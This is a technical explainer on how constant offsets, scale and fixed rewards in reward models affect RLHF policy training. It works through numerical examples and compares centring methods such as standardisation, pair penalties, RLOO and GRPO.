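Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, for an average true score of 1.58. If the policy is instead optimised with a score of 1.9 for the middle response, the order is unchanged, but the policy produces the responses 49%, 44% and 7% of the time, and the average true score falls to 1.42.

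A wrong scale is easier to repair than a wrong shape. Multiplying every score by 10 has no effect if we also multiply β by 10. Kallus gets the same result by fixing the total divergence from the reference policy instead of β. No choice of β can undo the change from 1 to 1.9. Applying the test of Skalse and colleagues to the common uses of a reward model gives:

| Use | Add a prompt offset | Multiply all scores by one number | Apply another increasing transformation |
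|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Best policy for a fixed β | No effect | Changes the result | Changes the result |
| Best policy for a fixed total divergence | No effect | No effect | Changes the result |
| Filtering at a fixed, non-zero cut-off | Changes the result | Changes the result | Changes the result |

Ranking the responses correctly still guarantees some improvement over the reference policy, but not how large it is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the best KL-penalised policy has a higher average true reward than the reference policy, provided the responses aren't all equally good. This is because the policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises with its true reward. In the example, both policies beat the reference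 policy's average of 1.

Preference comparisons also don't determine how fast training proceeds. Razin and colleagues measure the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. They prove a lower bound on training time that is proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of eight doubles the bound.

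To test this, they took the ground-truth reward model and squeezed its scores together while preserving every ranking. The squeezed model was therefore perfectly accurate, but its scores had a variance of only 0.111. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. All scores were on a common scale, so the squeezed model's low variance came from how its scores were distributed and not from their unit. When they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, true reward rose much more slowly under the squeezed model than under less accurate ones. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell for policies trained on imperfect reward models.

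Magnitudes matter too when a policy can't treat every prompt separately. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that must use one strategy for several prompts. The following scores are invented, but they give the same rankings as their example:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
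| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

Strategy C is the best overall, though it doesn't come first on any prompt. If its scores were 1 instead of 9, every ranking would stay the same but A would be the best. A method that uses only rankings can't pick the best strategy in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, a trained model can be worse than the best one available by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no algorithm that uses only rankings can always select the most preferred model.

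Choosing between these strategies requires knowing the sizes of the score differences, but not a zero point. Adding 100 to every score for prompt 3 would raise all three totals by 100, and C's total would still be 7 higher than A's.

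## Does the constant change the policy that is trained?

Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change which policy a training run produces. If C(x) is added to every score for prompt x, every policy's average score on that prompt rises by exactly C(x), because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The KL penalty doesn't change, because it doesn't involve the scores. Every policy's objective therefore rises by the same amount, the average of C(x) over the training prompts, so the best policy stays the same.

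Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result as their Lemma 2. They start from the earlier formula for the best policy, now with the normaliser Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula holds because the objective for one prompt can be rewritten as

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

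Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator of π* and every term of Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the factor cancels and π* does not change.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The best policy gives them in the ratio e to 1, or 73.1% and 26.9% of the time. If we add 10 to both scores, the ratio is e¹¹ to e¹⁰, which is still e to 1. Only Z(x) changes, from 1.86 to about 40,950. If we instead multiply the original scores by 10, the ratio becomes e¹⁰ to 1, and the policy gives the higher-scoring response 99.995% of the time. Cutting β to 0.1 and leaving the scores alone would have the same effect.

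Direct preference optimization relies on the fact that any C(x) gives the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues pick the C(x) that makes Z(x) equal 1, and prove that it is unique. In the example, this choice turns the scores into 0.38 and −0.62. Each score then equals β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so their method can fit the policy directly without computing Z(x).

### Why a finite sample is different

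A training run can't average over every possible response. It samples a few and estimates from them which way to move the policy's parameters. The simplest method, REINFORCE, relies on the identity

∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)].

The vector ∇log π(y|x) points in the direction that makes response y more probable. Each sampled response therefore pulls the policy towards itself in proportion to its score, or pushes it away if the score is negative. (Developers usually deduct the KL penalty from the score first. The examples below leave it out.)

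Now subtract a number b, called a baseline, from every score. The gradient changes by −b · E[∇log π(y|x)], and

E[∇log π(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline b from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that b can even come from the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Adding a prompt offset is the same as subtracting a baseline with the opposite sign, so it doesn't change the expected gradient either.

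It can change how far individual estimates fall from that expectation. Take a policy with a single parameter θ that gives the better of two responses with probability σ(θ). At θ = 0 both have probability one half, and ∇log π is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. Let their scores be 1 + c and c:

| c | Scores | Gradient from sampling the better response | Gradient from sampling the worse response | Mean | Variance |
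|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 11 and 10 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −11 | −10 and −11 | −5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 27.6 |

The variance is (c + 0.5)²/4. With c = 10, we must average 441 samples to get an estimate as precise as a single sample gives with c = 0. With c = −0.5, one sample gives the exact gradient, whichever response is sampled.

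Real policies never reach zero variance, but Han and Hu's general formula has the same form, with a term that grows as the square of the offset left after subtracting the baseline. The baseline that minimises the variance is an average of the scores, weighted by the squared length of each response's ∇log π. In the table the two weights are equal, so the plain average is best. In a language model this weight grows with response length, and longer responses often score higher, so Han and Hu warn that the plain average may be far from optimal. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) also derives a variance-minimising baseline for language models by this method.

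The rows for c = 10 and c = −11 have the same mean and variance, but the policy would train differently under each. With c = 10 it moves towards whatever it samples, and with c = −11 it moves away. Suppose c = 10 and the policy samples the worse response in one step of size 0.1. Then θ falls to −0.5 and the policy gives the worse response 62% of the time, so it will probably sample it again and move further in the wrong direction. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the two patterns committal and non-committal behaviour, and finds that pairs of baselines with equal variance lead to different training runs. For natural policy gradient, it proves that even the minimum-variance baseline can leave the policy stuck on a suboptimal choice, while some larger baselines guarantee that it reaches the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that reducing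 committal behaviour may matter more than reducing variance.

### A value function absorbs the constant, but not at once

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, learns its baseline using a second network, the value function, which predicts the final score from the prompt and the tokens so far. PPO trains the policy on the advantage, which is roughly the score minus this prediction. If a reward model gives every response to some prompt 10 extra points, the value function learns to predict 10 more for that prompt, and the advantage returns to its previous value.

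Until then, whatever part of the offset the value function hasn't learned acts like c in the table. Suppose the scores are 11 and 10, and the value function starts at 0 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the average score at each update. If the policy stayed at one half, the variance would start at 27.6, fall to 3.4 after 10 updates and to 0.05 after 30. But the policy also takes 30 steps during those updates, and the early ones are almost pure noise.

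The part of the constant that the value function hasn't learned can also push the policy in a consistent direction. PPO usually spreads a prediction error at the end of a response over the earlier tokens, shrinking it by a factor λ, often 0.95, for each token back. If the value function's predictions are 5 too low everywhere, the token that ends the response gets an extra advantage of 5, while a token 20 places earlier gets 5 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1.8. This pushes the policy towards ending the response, whereas predictions that are 5 too high push it towards continuing.

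A common remedy is to start the value function as a copy of the reward model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) did this in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, and they say it can greatly improve the first gradients. The copy is still wrong at most tokens, because the reward model's loss uses only its output at the special token that marks the end of a text and does not constrain its outputs at other tokens. In one response they print, the outputs at the earlier tokens lie mostly between −4 and −7, while the output at the last token is 0.65.

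Rafailov and colleagues' method sets the quantity β · log Z(x) to zero. They note that leaving it in the scores doesn't affect the best policy but can make the gradient noisy. A value function can learn this quantity, but they warn that the function may be hard to train.

The difficulty of learning an offset is clearest in tasks that never end. The value function there predicts the discounted return. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises this return by c/(1 − γ), or 100c when γ = 0.99. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states whose values at γ = 0.99 are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. These values differ by only one or two points, so a 2% error in learning the common 100 would be enough to hide the differences that matter for choosing between states. In a small test with seven states, a learner that had to discover the offset took much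 longer to become as accurate as one that knew it from the start. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1 and one score at the end, so the offset enters the values only once.

Some algorithms have no separate policy and choose the action with the highest estimated value. For these, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that shifting the rewards is like changing the starting estimates. After a large positive shift, actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones, so it keeps choosing them. A negative shift makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores more.

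### Fixed rewards for unfinished or invalid outputs

So far, every output's reward has included the constant. In many training set-ups this isn't true, because some outputs get a fixed reward that doesn't come from the reward model.

Suppose the reference policy hits the length limit on 2% of its attempts, and the developers give these cut-off responses a reward of 0. For simplicity, suppose also that the reward model gives every finished response a score of −5. With β = 1, the best policy gives finished responses a weight of 0.98 × e⁻⁵ = 0.0066 and cut-off ones a weight of 0.02 × e⁰ = 0.02, so it fails to finish 75% of its responses. At β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues use, it would almost never finish one. The reward model would fit the preference data equally well if we added 5 or 10 to all its scores, but with β = 1, adding 5 would keep the share of cut-off responses at 2%, while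 adding 10 would reduce it to about 0.01%.

Subtracting the average reward afterwards doesn't help, because the problem comes from the gap between the fixed reward for cut-off responses and the scores of finished ones, which subtraction doesn't change. If a batch has 98 finished responses that score −5 and 2 cut-off ones that receive a fixed reward of 0, the average is −4.9. After subtraction, each finished response gets −0.1 and each cut-off one gets +4.9.

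Huang and colleagues use such a fixed reward. If a summary doesn't contain the end-of-text token within the length limit, they replace its score with −1. They need a substitute because the reward model has learned to score texts only at that token, and they also want to encourage short summaries. Whether −1 is a punishment depends on the other summaries' scores. When they trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models from four random seeds, the average score on validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds.

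They guard against this by first shifting the reward model so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. Individual summaries can still score below 0. For one post about a man who has feelings for a friend, their largest reward model gives the reference summary −1.66 and a finished summary from the starting policy −3.42. An unfinished summary would have received a higher reward than either. Their trained policies did learn to end their summaries, and on this post the PPO policy's summary scores 2.87, well above what an unfinished one would have received.

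Agent training has the same problem, because agents can fail in more ways than running out of space. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web over up to 75 rounds of tool use. A language model scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The agent gains 0.1 for a correct answer that it reached without being forced to use a tool, and loses 0.1 for each of several bad habits, such as repeating a search. If it calls more than one tool in any round, its whole reward is 0. An agent with a wrong answer and two bad habits would otherwise get −0.2, which is less than the 0 it would get for breaking the tool rule, so Tang and colleagues raise every negative reward to 0.

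This works because a score of 0 from their judge means a completely wrong answer. An ordinary reward model's scores might average −5, and the same floor would then turn almost every reward into 0, leaving the agent with very little to learn from.

*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any run that the token limit cuts off. A complete run gets a score from a written rubric, minus 0.6 if the final response contains no reasoning. A complete run without reasoning would score lower than a cut-off run if its rubric score were below 0.1. ThinkPrune gives zero to any response that exceeds a token limit, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Zero is a safe choice if a program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because no response can score lower. The survey contrasts ThinkPrune with DAPO, where the penalty grows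 with the size of the overrun. If developers subtract a penalty from a response's own score, the offset doesn't change the size of the penalty, because the overlong response receives the offset too.

### A constant paid at every step

When the policy can influence how many steps it takes, a constant per step acts as the length bonus described earlier. Suppose an agent can quit after 1 step, solve its task in 8 steps for a reward of 1, or wander about for 20 steps until time runs out. Without discounting, its total rewards are:

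| Constant added per step | Quit | Solve the task | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −4 |

Solving the task is best only in the top row. A small positive constant makes wandering best, and a small negative one makes quitting best.

Researchers have seen agents prolong episodes when rewards are positive and end them early when rewards are negative. In a form of imitation learning called GAIL, the reward comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and developers can choose a formula that makes the reward always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that with positive rewards, agents always ran to the time limit and never learned the task. With negative rewards, they did better when completing the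 task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, the agents ended them in those ways and their success rate fell. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a simulated pendulum whose controller receives a penalty at every step and learns to end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

A per-step bonus can also be useful. In a simulated walking task, *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step on which the walker hadn't fallen. The walker did best with a bonus of 1. With 0 it rarely discovered how to walk, and with 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task.

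Preference data can leave this constant undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that its value can determine whether an agent gets more reward by ending its episode. The paper's remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing forever in a final state with reward 0, which gives the other rewards a fixed reference point.

This problem does not arise when a language model gets one score per response, but it does with a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used such a model to train language models on mathematics problems. In one version, they took the average reward per step in the other responses to the same problem and subtracted it from every step's reward. If that average is 0.1, a solution with 2 steps loses 0.2 and one with 10 steps loses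 1. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step. The baseline did harm because the total subtracted depended on the response, and the proof above holds only if it does not. They fixed this by subtracting one number from each token's total future reward instead of from every step's reward.

### Clipping and old samples

Clipping the scores is the simplest way to lose the invariance. If a pipeline limits scores to the range from −5 to 5, scores of 1 and 0 pass through unchanged. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 10, which are both clipped to 5, so the difference between the two responses is lost.

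In practice, the responses often come from a policy π̂ that differs slightly from the policy π being trained, either because the policy has changed since it generated them or because the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains. Developers correct for this by multiplying each response's gradient by the ratio π(y|x)/π̂(y|x). With the exact ratio, a constant still cancels. But the ratio can become very large, so developers usually cap it, and Han and Hu show that a constant then no longer cancels.

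Suppose π̂ gave two responses with equal probability, and the current policy gives the better one 80% of the time. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and ∇log π is 0.2 and −0.8. With the exact ratios, a constant of 1 contributes

0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.

If we cap the ratio at 1.2, the first term falls to 0.12 and the sum is −0.04. With scores of 1 and 0, the expected gradient is 0.12, which is slightly below the correct 0.16 but has the right sign. Adding 10 to both scores adds 10 × −0.04 = −0.4 to the gradient, which becomes −0.28, so training makes the better response less likely. Subtracting the average score of the responses to the same prompt removes the constant, so it can't cause this reversal.

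PPO's clipping rule depends on the sign of the advantage. It removes the incentive to raise a response's probability further when the advantage is positive, or to lower it further when the advantage is negative. An offset that the value function hasn't yet learned can turn a negative advantage positive, and so change which updates the rule blocks.

Some developers add a constant on purpose. AsymRE, a method from Meta, trains on older responses without the correcting ratio and lowers the baseline by a fixed amount δ. The loss for a response with score r and group average r̄ is then

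−(r − r̄ + δ) · log π(y|x) = −(r − r̄) · log π(y|x) − δ · log π(y|x).

The last term is ordinary supervised training on the old response, regardless of its score. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore interprets the constant as a regulariser that keeps the policy close to the older one. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, with a KL penalty, the same shift amounts to pessimism, a standard safeguard against overestimating responses that the old data cover poorly.

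## How are rewards centred before policy optimisation, and what does each method fix?

Preference data don't determine the zero point, so developers have to choose one. They usually shift the scores so that some set of responses averages zero, and their methods differ mainly in which responses they average over. To compare the methods, suppose a reward model scores four responses to a tax question 9, 7, 5 and 3.

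### One constant for every prompt

OpenAI's early projects subtracted a single number from all scores. Ziegler and colleagues also divided by a standard deviation:

r′(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ) / s.

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the original language model's responses to prompts from the training set. They say they did this to keep the scale consistent across training. This mattered most in the runs where they kept collecting comparisons, because in those runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random head. If μ = 1 and s = 4, our four scores become 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

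Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept only the subtraction. After training their reward model, they shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using demonstrations, which are responses written by labelers. Their reason is the one proved earlier, that shifting the scores doesn't change the loss. The shift needs only a bias, the number b in the linear head. If the human-written responses average 3, our four scores become 6, 4, 2 and 0.

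The meaning of a zero score depends on which responses developers centre on. If they use the starting policy's responses, the average score during training shows how much the policy has improved according to the reward model. If they use human-written responses, it shows how the reward model rates the policy compared with people. In Stiennon and colleagues' evaluations, people preferred a large supervised model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time, so a policy that started from such a model would probably begin slightly below zero if scores were centred on human-written summaries.

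Subtracting a single constant can't give every prompt a mean of zero, although Rafailov and colleagues describe the earlier practice as doing so. If human-written responses average 5 on one prompt and 1 on another, subtracting 3 makes the overall mean zero but leaves the two averages at 2 and −2, still 4 apart. Likewise, if our reward model added 10 to every score for the tax question, the averages over thousands of prompts would barely change, so standardising would give 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3, and centring on human-written responses would give 16, 14, 12 and 10.

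Standardising also lets prompt offsets affect the scale of the rewards. The variance of all the scores is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompt means. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompt means have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is √(1 + 9) = 3.16, and dividing by it shrinks a difference of 1 between two responses to 0.32. For a fixed β, this has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 3.16. Two reward models that share a best policy because they differ only in their prompt offsets can therefore have different best policies after standardising.

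Global centring helps with the problems that a global offset causes. It puts typical scores at a known distance from any fixed reward given to cut-off responses, and it leaves a new value function with less to learn.

### Centring while the reward model learns

Developers can also add a term to the reward model's loss that pulls the scores towards zero. The commonest version penalises the sum of the two scores in each pair:

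loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum. If the network could set every score freely, training would bring the sum to zero and leave the difference unchanged, so scores of 2 and 1 would become 0.5 and −0.5. This removes both the global offset and the prompt offset, because each pair is centred separately.

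TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, includes this penalty. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide credits it to a 2023 study of reward model ensembles by Eisenstein and colleagues. The penalty is off by default, and the recommended value of η is 0.01. At that value, it pushes each score down by 0.02 times the pair's sum. For scores of 102 and 101, it pushes by 4.06, compared with 0.269 for the preference term. For scores of 2 and 1, it pushes by only 0.06.

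If labelers rank more than two responses, the penalty no longer leaves the differences alone. For K responses to one prompt, summing (rᵢ + rⱼ)² over all pairs gives

(K − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)².

The first term vanishes when K = 2. For our four scores, the total is 904. Shifting them to 3, 1, −1 and −3 reduces it to 40, and halving the shifted scores reduces it to 10. The penalty therefore favours smaller differences between scores as well as a mean of zero.

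Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, use a penalty that does this even for single pairs. The distribution of their reward model's scores fluctuated a lot during training, so they penalised the square of each score. For scores r⁺ and r⁻,

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = ½(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ½(r⁺ − r⁻)².

The first part centres the pair and the second limits the gap. With a weight of λ, the second part is the (λ/2)d² penalty from earlier, which keeps the gap in a one-vote pair finite. The squared-score penalty therefore acts on both offsets and restrains the scale without setting it to a particular value.

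In a real network, the sum and the difference depend on the same parameters, so even the pair penalty can affect rankings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this penalty in *BaseReward*, on reward models that judge responses about images as well as text. Benchmark results generally got worse as they raised its weight from 0 to 0.1, and they left it out of their final model. One possible reason is that the network has to learn to predict and cancel an offset for every prompt, which doesn't help it tell good responses from bad ones.

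### Does the new zero point make a reward model better?

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, report that a centring penalty improved their reward models. For each batch of B pairs, they add λm² to the loss, where m is the mean of all 2B scores. They used 128 pairs per batch and mostly λ = 0.001. If the network added 10 points to the scores of both responses to one prompt, m would rise by only 20/256, or about 0.08. The penalty therefore controls the global offset but has little effect on the offsets of individual prompts.

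Hong and colleagues were mainly concerned about overconfidence. As training separates chosen from rejected responses, the lengths of the network's hidden-state vectors vary increasingly, and they blame this for poor results on unfamiliar text. To test their penalty, they trained reward models on 51,200 pairs labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM. They then measured how closely each model's rankings matched ArmoRM's on new prompts, with responses from language models that hadn't contributed to the training data. The figures below are Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

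| Training loss | Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Bradley-Terry plus the batch penalty | 0.631 | 0.611 |
| Hinge loss, which stops widening a gap once it reaches a set size | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Bradley-Terry plus terms pushing chosen scores above 0 and rejected scores below 0 | 0.585 | 0.556 |

The improvement in the second row must have come from the penalty changing the differences between scores, not from the new zero point. These rankings compare responses to the same prompt, so subtracting m from an ordinary reward model's scores after training would leave its τ exactly the same. The loss in the last row also fixes a zero, but it drives scores apart and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry. That fits the idea that limiting the gaps between scores helps. But the hinge loss limits the gaps too, and it made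 almost no difference to one model and hurt the other.

It isn't clear how the batch penalty would restrain extreme scores. As defined, it pushes every score in a batch by the same amount in the same direction, so it doesn't single out extreme ones. But the paper also gives a gradient in which the push on each score is proportional to that score. This is the gradient of a different penalty, on the average squared score, which does act on extreme scores and is essentially the one in ChatGLM-RLHF. If the definition is correct, any restraint must be indirect. For example, the reward head in these experiments may have no bias term, in which case the network could lower its average score only by changing its weights or hidden states. An experiment comparing the batch penalty with a squared-score penalty would help settle this.

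Hong and colleagues also trained larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses. In its hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style, and in its easy pairs the better one does. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 55.7% and reduced it on easy pairs from 87.4% to 81.9%. The penalised models seem to have relied less on style, but their overall accuracy stayed at about 70%, the same as for a reward model without the penalty. The change may still be worthwhile, since accuracy on hard pairs was the best predictor of a trained policy's performance in the RM-Bench paper.

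The team then used the λ = 0.001 model to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model, and its responses were 39% shorter. The training algorithm rewarded each response with its score minus the score of one other response to the same prompt, so the zero point can't have mattered here either. The scale of the scores could have mattered, because both runs used the same KL penalty weight, β = 0.05. If the λ penalty made score differences smaller, the KL penalty would have held the policy closer to its starting point. Another team had trained and published the ordinary reward model, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

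### A separate zero for each prompt

Hou and colleagues needed more than a global shift. Their scores varied widely between tasks such as mathematics, creative writing and role-play, so a high score didn't reliably mean a good response. Before training the policy, they had the starting model write one reference response y_ref to each prompt, and they then used the reward

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

Subtracting the reference response's score cancels any prompt offset C(x), because the offset appears in both scores. If the reference response to the tax question scores 8, our four scores become 1, −1, −3 and −5, and they stay the same if the reward model adds 10 to every score for this prompt. The judge in StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* works on the same principle.

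In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take k responses from the starting model to the same prompt and subtract their average score from each reward. If that average is 5, our scores become 4, 2, 0 and −2. Averaging helps because a single reference response may be unusually good or bad. If scores within a prompt have variance v, the average of k responses estimates the prompt's mean with an error variance of v/k. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 within prompts and 3 between them, global centring leaves prompt offsets with a variance of 9. Subtracting one reference score reduces that variance to 1, and subtracting the average of five reduces it to 0.2. But if prompt means varied less than the responses to a single prompt, subtracting one reference score would add more variance than it removed.

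Any remaining error is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy. Any benefit must come from the training process, where the evidence is mixed. Hou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with and without the reference score. Reward rose similarly in both runs, but with the reference it started near zero, which they say made training more stable. They didn't need any other normalisation of rewards or advantages. They also write that the run without the reference drifted less from the starting model. They call this expected, so they may have swapped the two runs in that sentence.

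Shen and colleagues report larger gains. Human evaluators preferred their policy to one trained with ordinary PPO on four test sets, where wins exceeded losses by 6 to 28 percentage points. They argue that subtracting the baseline reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. However, their theorem is about the average reward on a prompt. The expected policy gradient depends on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and the subtraction doesn't change those differences.

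Some of the gain may instead have come from rescaling the rewards, because their version of PPO also divides rewards by a running standard deviation. With the numbers above, that standard deviation would be about 3.2 with the prompt offsets left in and about 1.1 after subtracting the average of five responses. The same difference between two responses would then count almost three times as much relative to the KL penalty, unless the penalty was also divided. A run of ordinary PPO with a smaller β would test this.

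*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also adds a constant to the rewards for each prompt so that they average about zero, and suggests that this helps to stabilise training. Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate a prompt offset, which they call prompt-template bias, while training the reward model rather than from sampled responses. They then use it to correct the scores during policy training.

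In general, a function of the prompt alone, fitted to the scores by least squares, learns the average score for each prompt. It can then estimate the average for a new prompt without sampling responses, though not exactly. PPO's value function does much the same when it predicts the final score before the policy generates any tokens.

### Subtracting the group mean

A fixed baseline becomes outdated as the policy improves. If the policy's responses come to score 4 points more than the starting model's, nearly every reward is positive and the value function has to learn this 4-point offset. Algorithms that sample several responses to each prompt avoid this by computing the baseline from the current policy's responses.

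REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the algorithm that Hong and colleagues used, subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group. For a group of K responses with mean r̄, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ = (K/(K − 1)) · (rᵢ − r̄).

For our group, the response that scores 9 has rivals that average 5, so its advantage is 4. The four advantages are 4, 1.33, −1.33 and −4. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

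Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s_group.

Here r̄ = 6 and s_group = 2.24, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. C(x) adds the same amount to each score and to the mean, so both algorithms cancel it exactly.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes any scale specific to the prompt. This could be useful if labelers are more reliable on some prompts than on others, but it also removes real differences in how much the responses vary in quality. Scores of 6.03, 6.01, 5.99 and 5.97 produce the same advantages as 9, 7, 5 and 3. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people prefer the best response to the worst 51.5% of the time in the first group and 99.8% in the second, yet GRPO would give both groups equal weight. Hou and colleagues, who used PPO, sampled several responses to each prompt before training and dropped the prompts whose scores varied too little.

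The next table applies each method to the original scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. For the penalties, it shows the scores that would result if the network could set them freely. For the batch penalty, it also assumes a batch mean of 2.

| Method | Responses averaged over | Result | Global offset | Prompt offset | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising on the starting policy | Its responses to all prompts | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | Removed | Kept, but shrunk | Set by the overall spread |
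| Centring on human-written responses | Demonstrations for all prompts | 6, 4, 2, 0 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Batch penalty | All pairs in a batch | 7, 5, 3, 1 | Reduced | Mostly kept | Not directly affected |
| Pair penalty | The two responses in each pair | 3, 1, −1, −3, or closer together | Reduced | Reduced | Kept for single pairs, reduced for rankings |
| Squared-score penalty | Each response separately | Closer together than 3, 1, −1, −3 | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
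| One reference response | One response to the same prompt | 1, −1, −3, −5 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Contrastive rewards | k responses to the same prompt | 4, 2, 0, −2 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| RLOO | The rest of the group | 4, 1.33, −1.33, −4 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| GRPO | The whole group | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | Removed | Removed | Set to 1 in each group |

Group advantages average zero at every stage of training, so developers can't use them to tell whether the policy is improving. They have to track the raw scores from before subtracting the group mean.

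### When a separate centring step is redundant

Many current pipelines use GRPO or one of its variants. If such a pipeline feeds raw scores into the group calculation, centring them first has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant shared by all the scores. Best-of-n sampling doesn't need centring either. With PPO, the value function eventually learns the offset, so centring mainly helps by avoiding noisy early updates.

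Centring the scores first still matters if the pipeline clips them, mixes them with fixed rewards or otherwise changes them before subtracting the group mean, but a global shift may not be enough. Suppose the scores average zero over the whole dataset, but on one prompt three finished responses score −3, −5 and −7. A fourth response hits the length limit and gets a fixed reward of −1. The group mean is −4, so the advantages before any division are 1, −1 and −3 for the finished responses and 3 for the unfinished one, which training then makes more likely.

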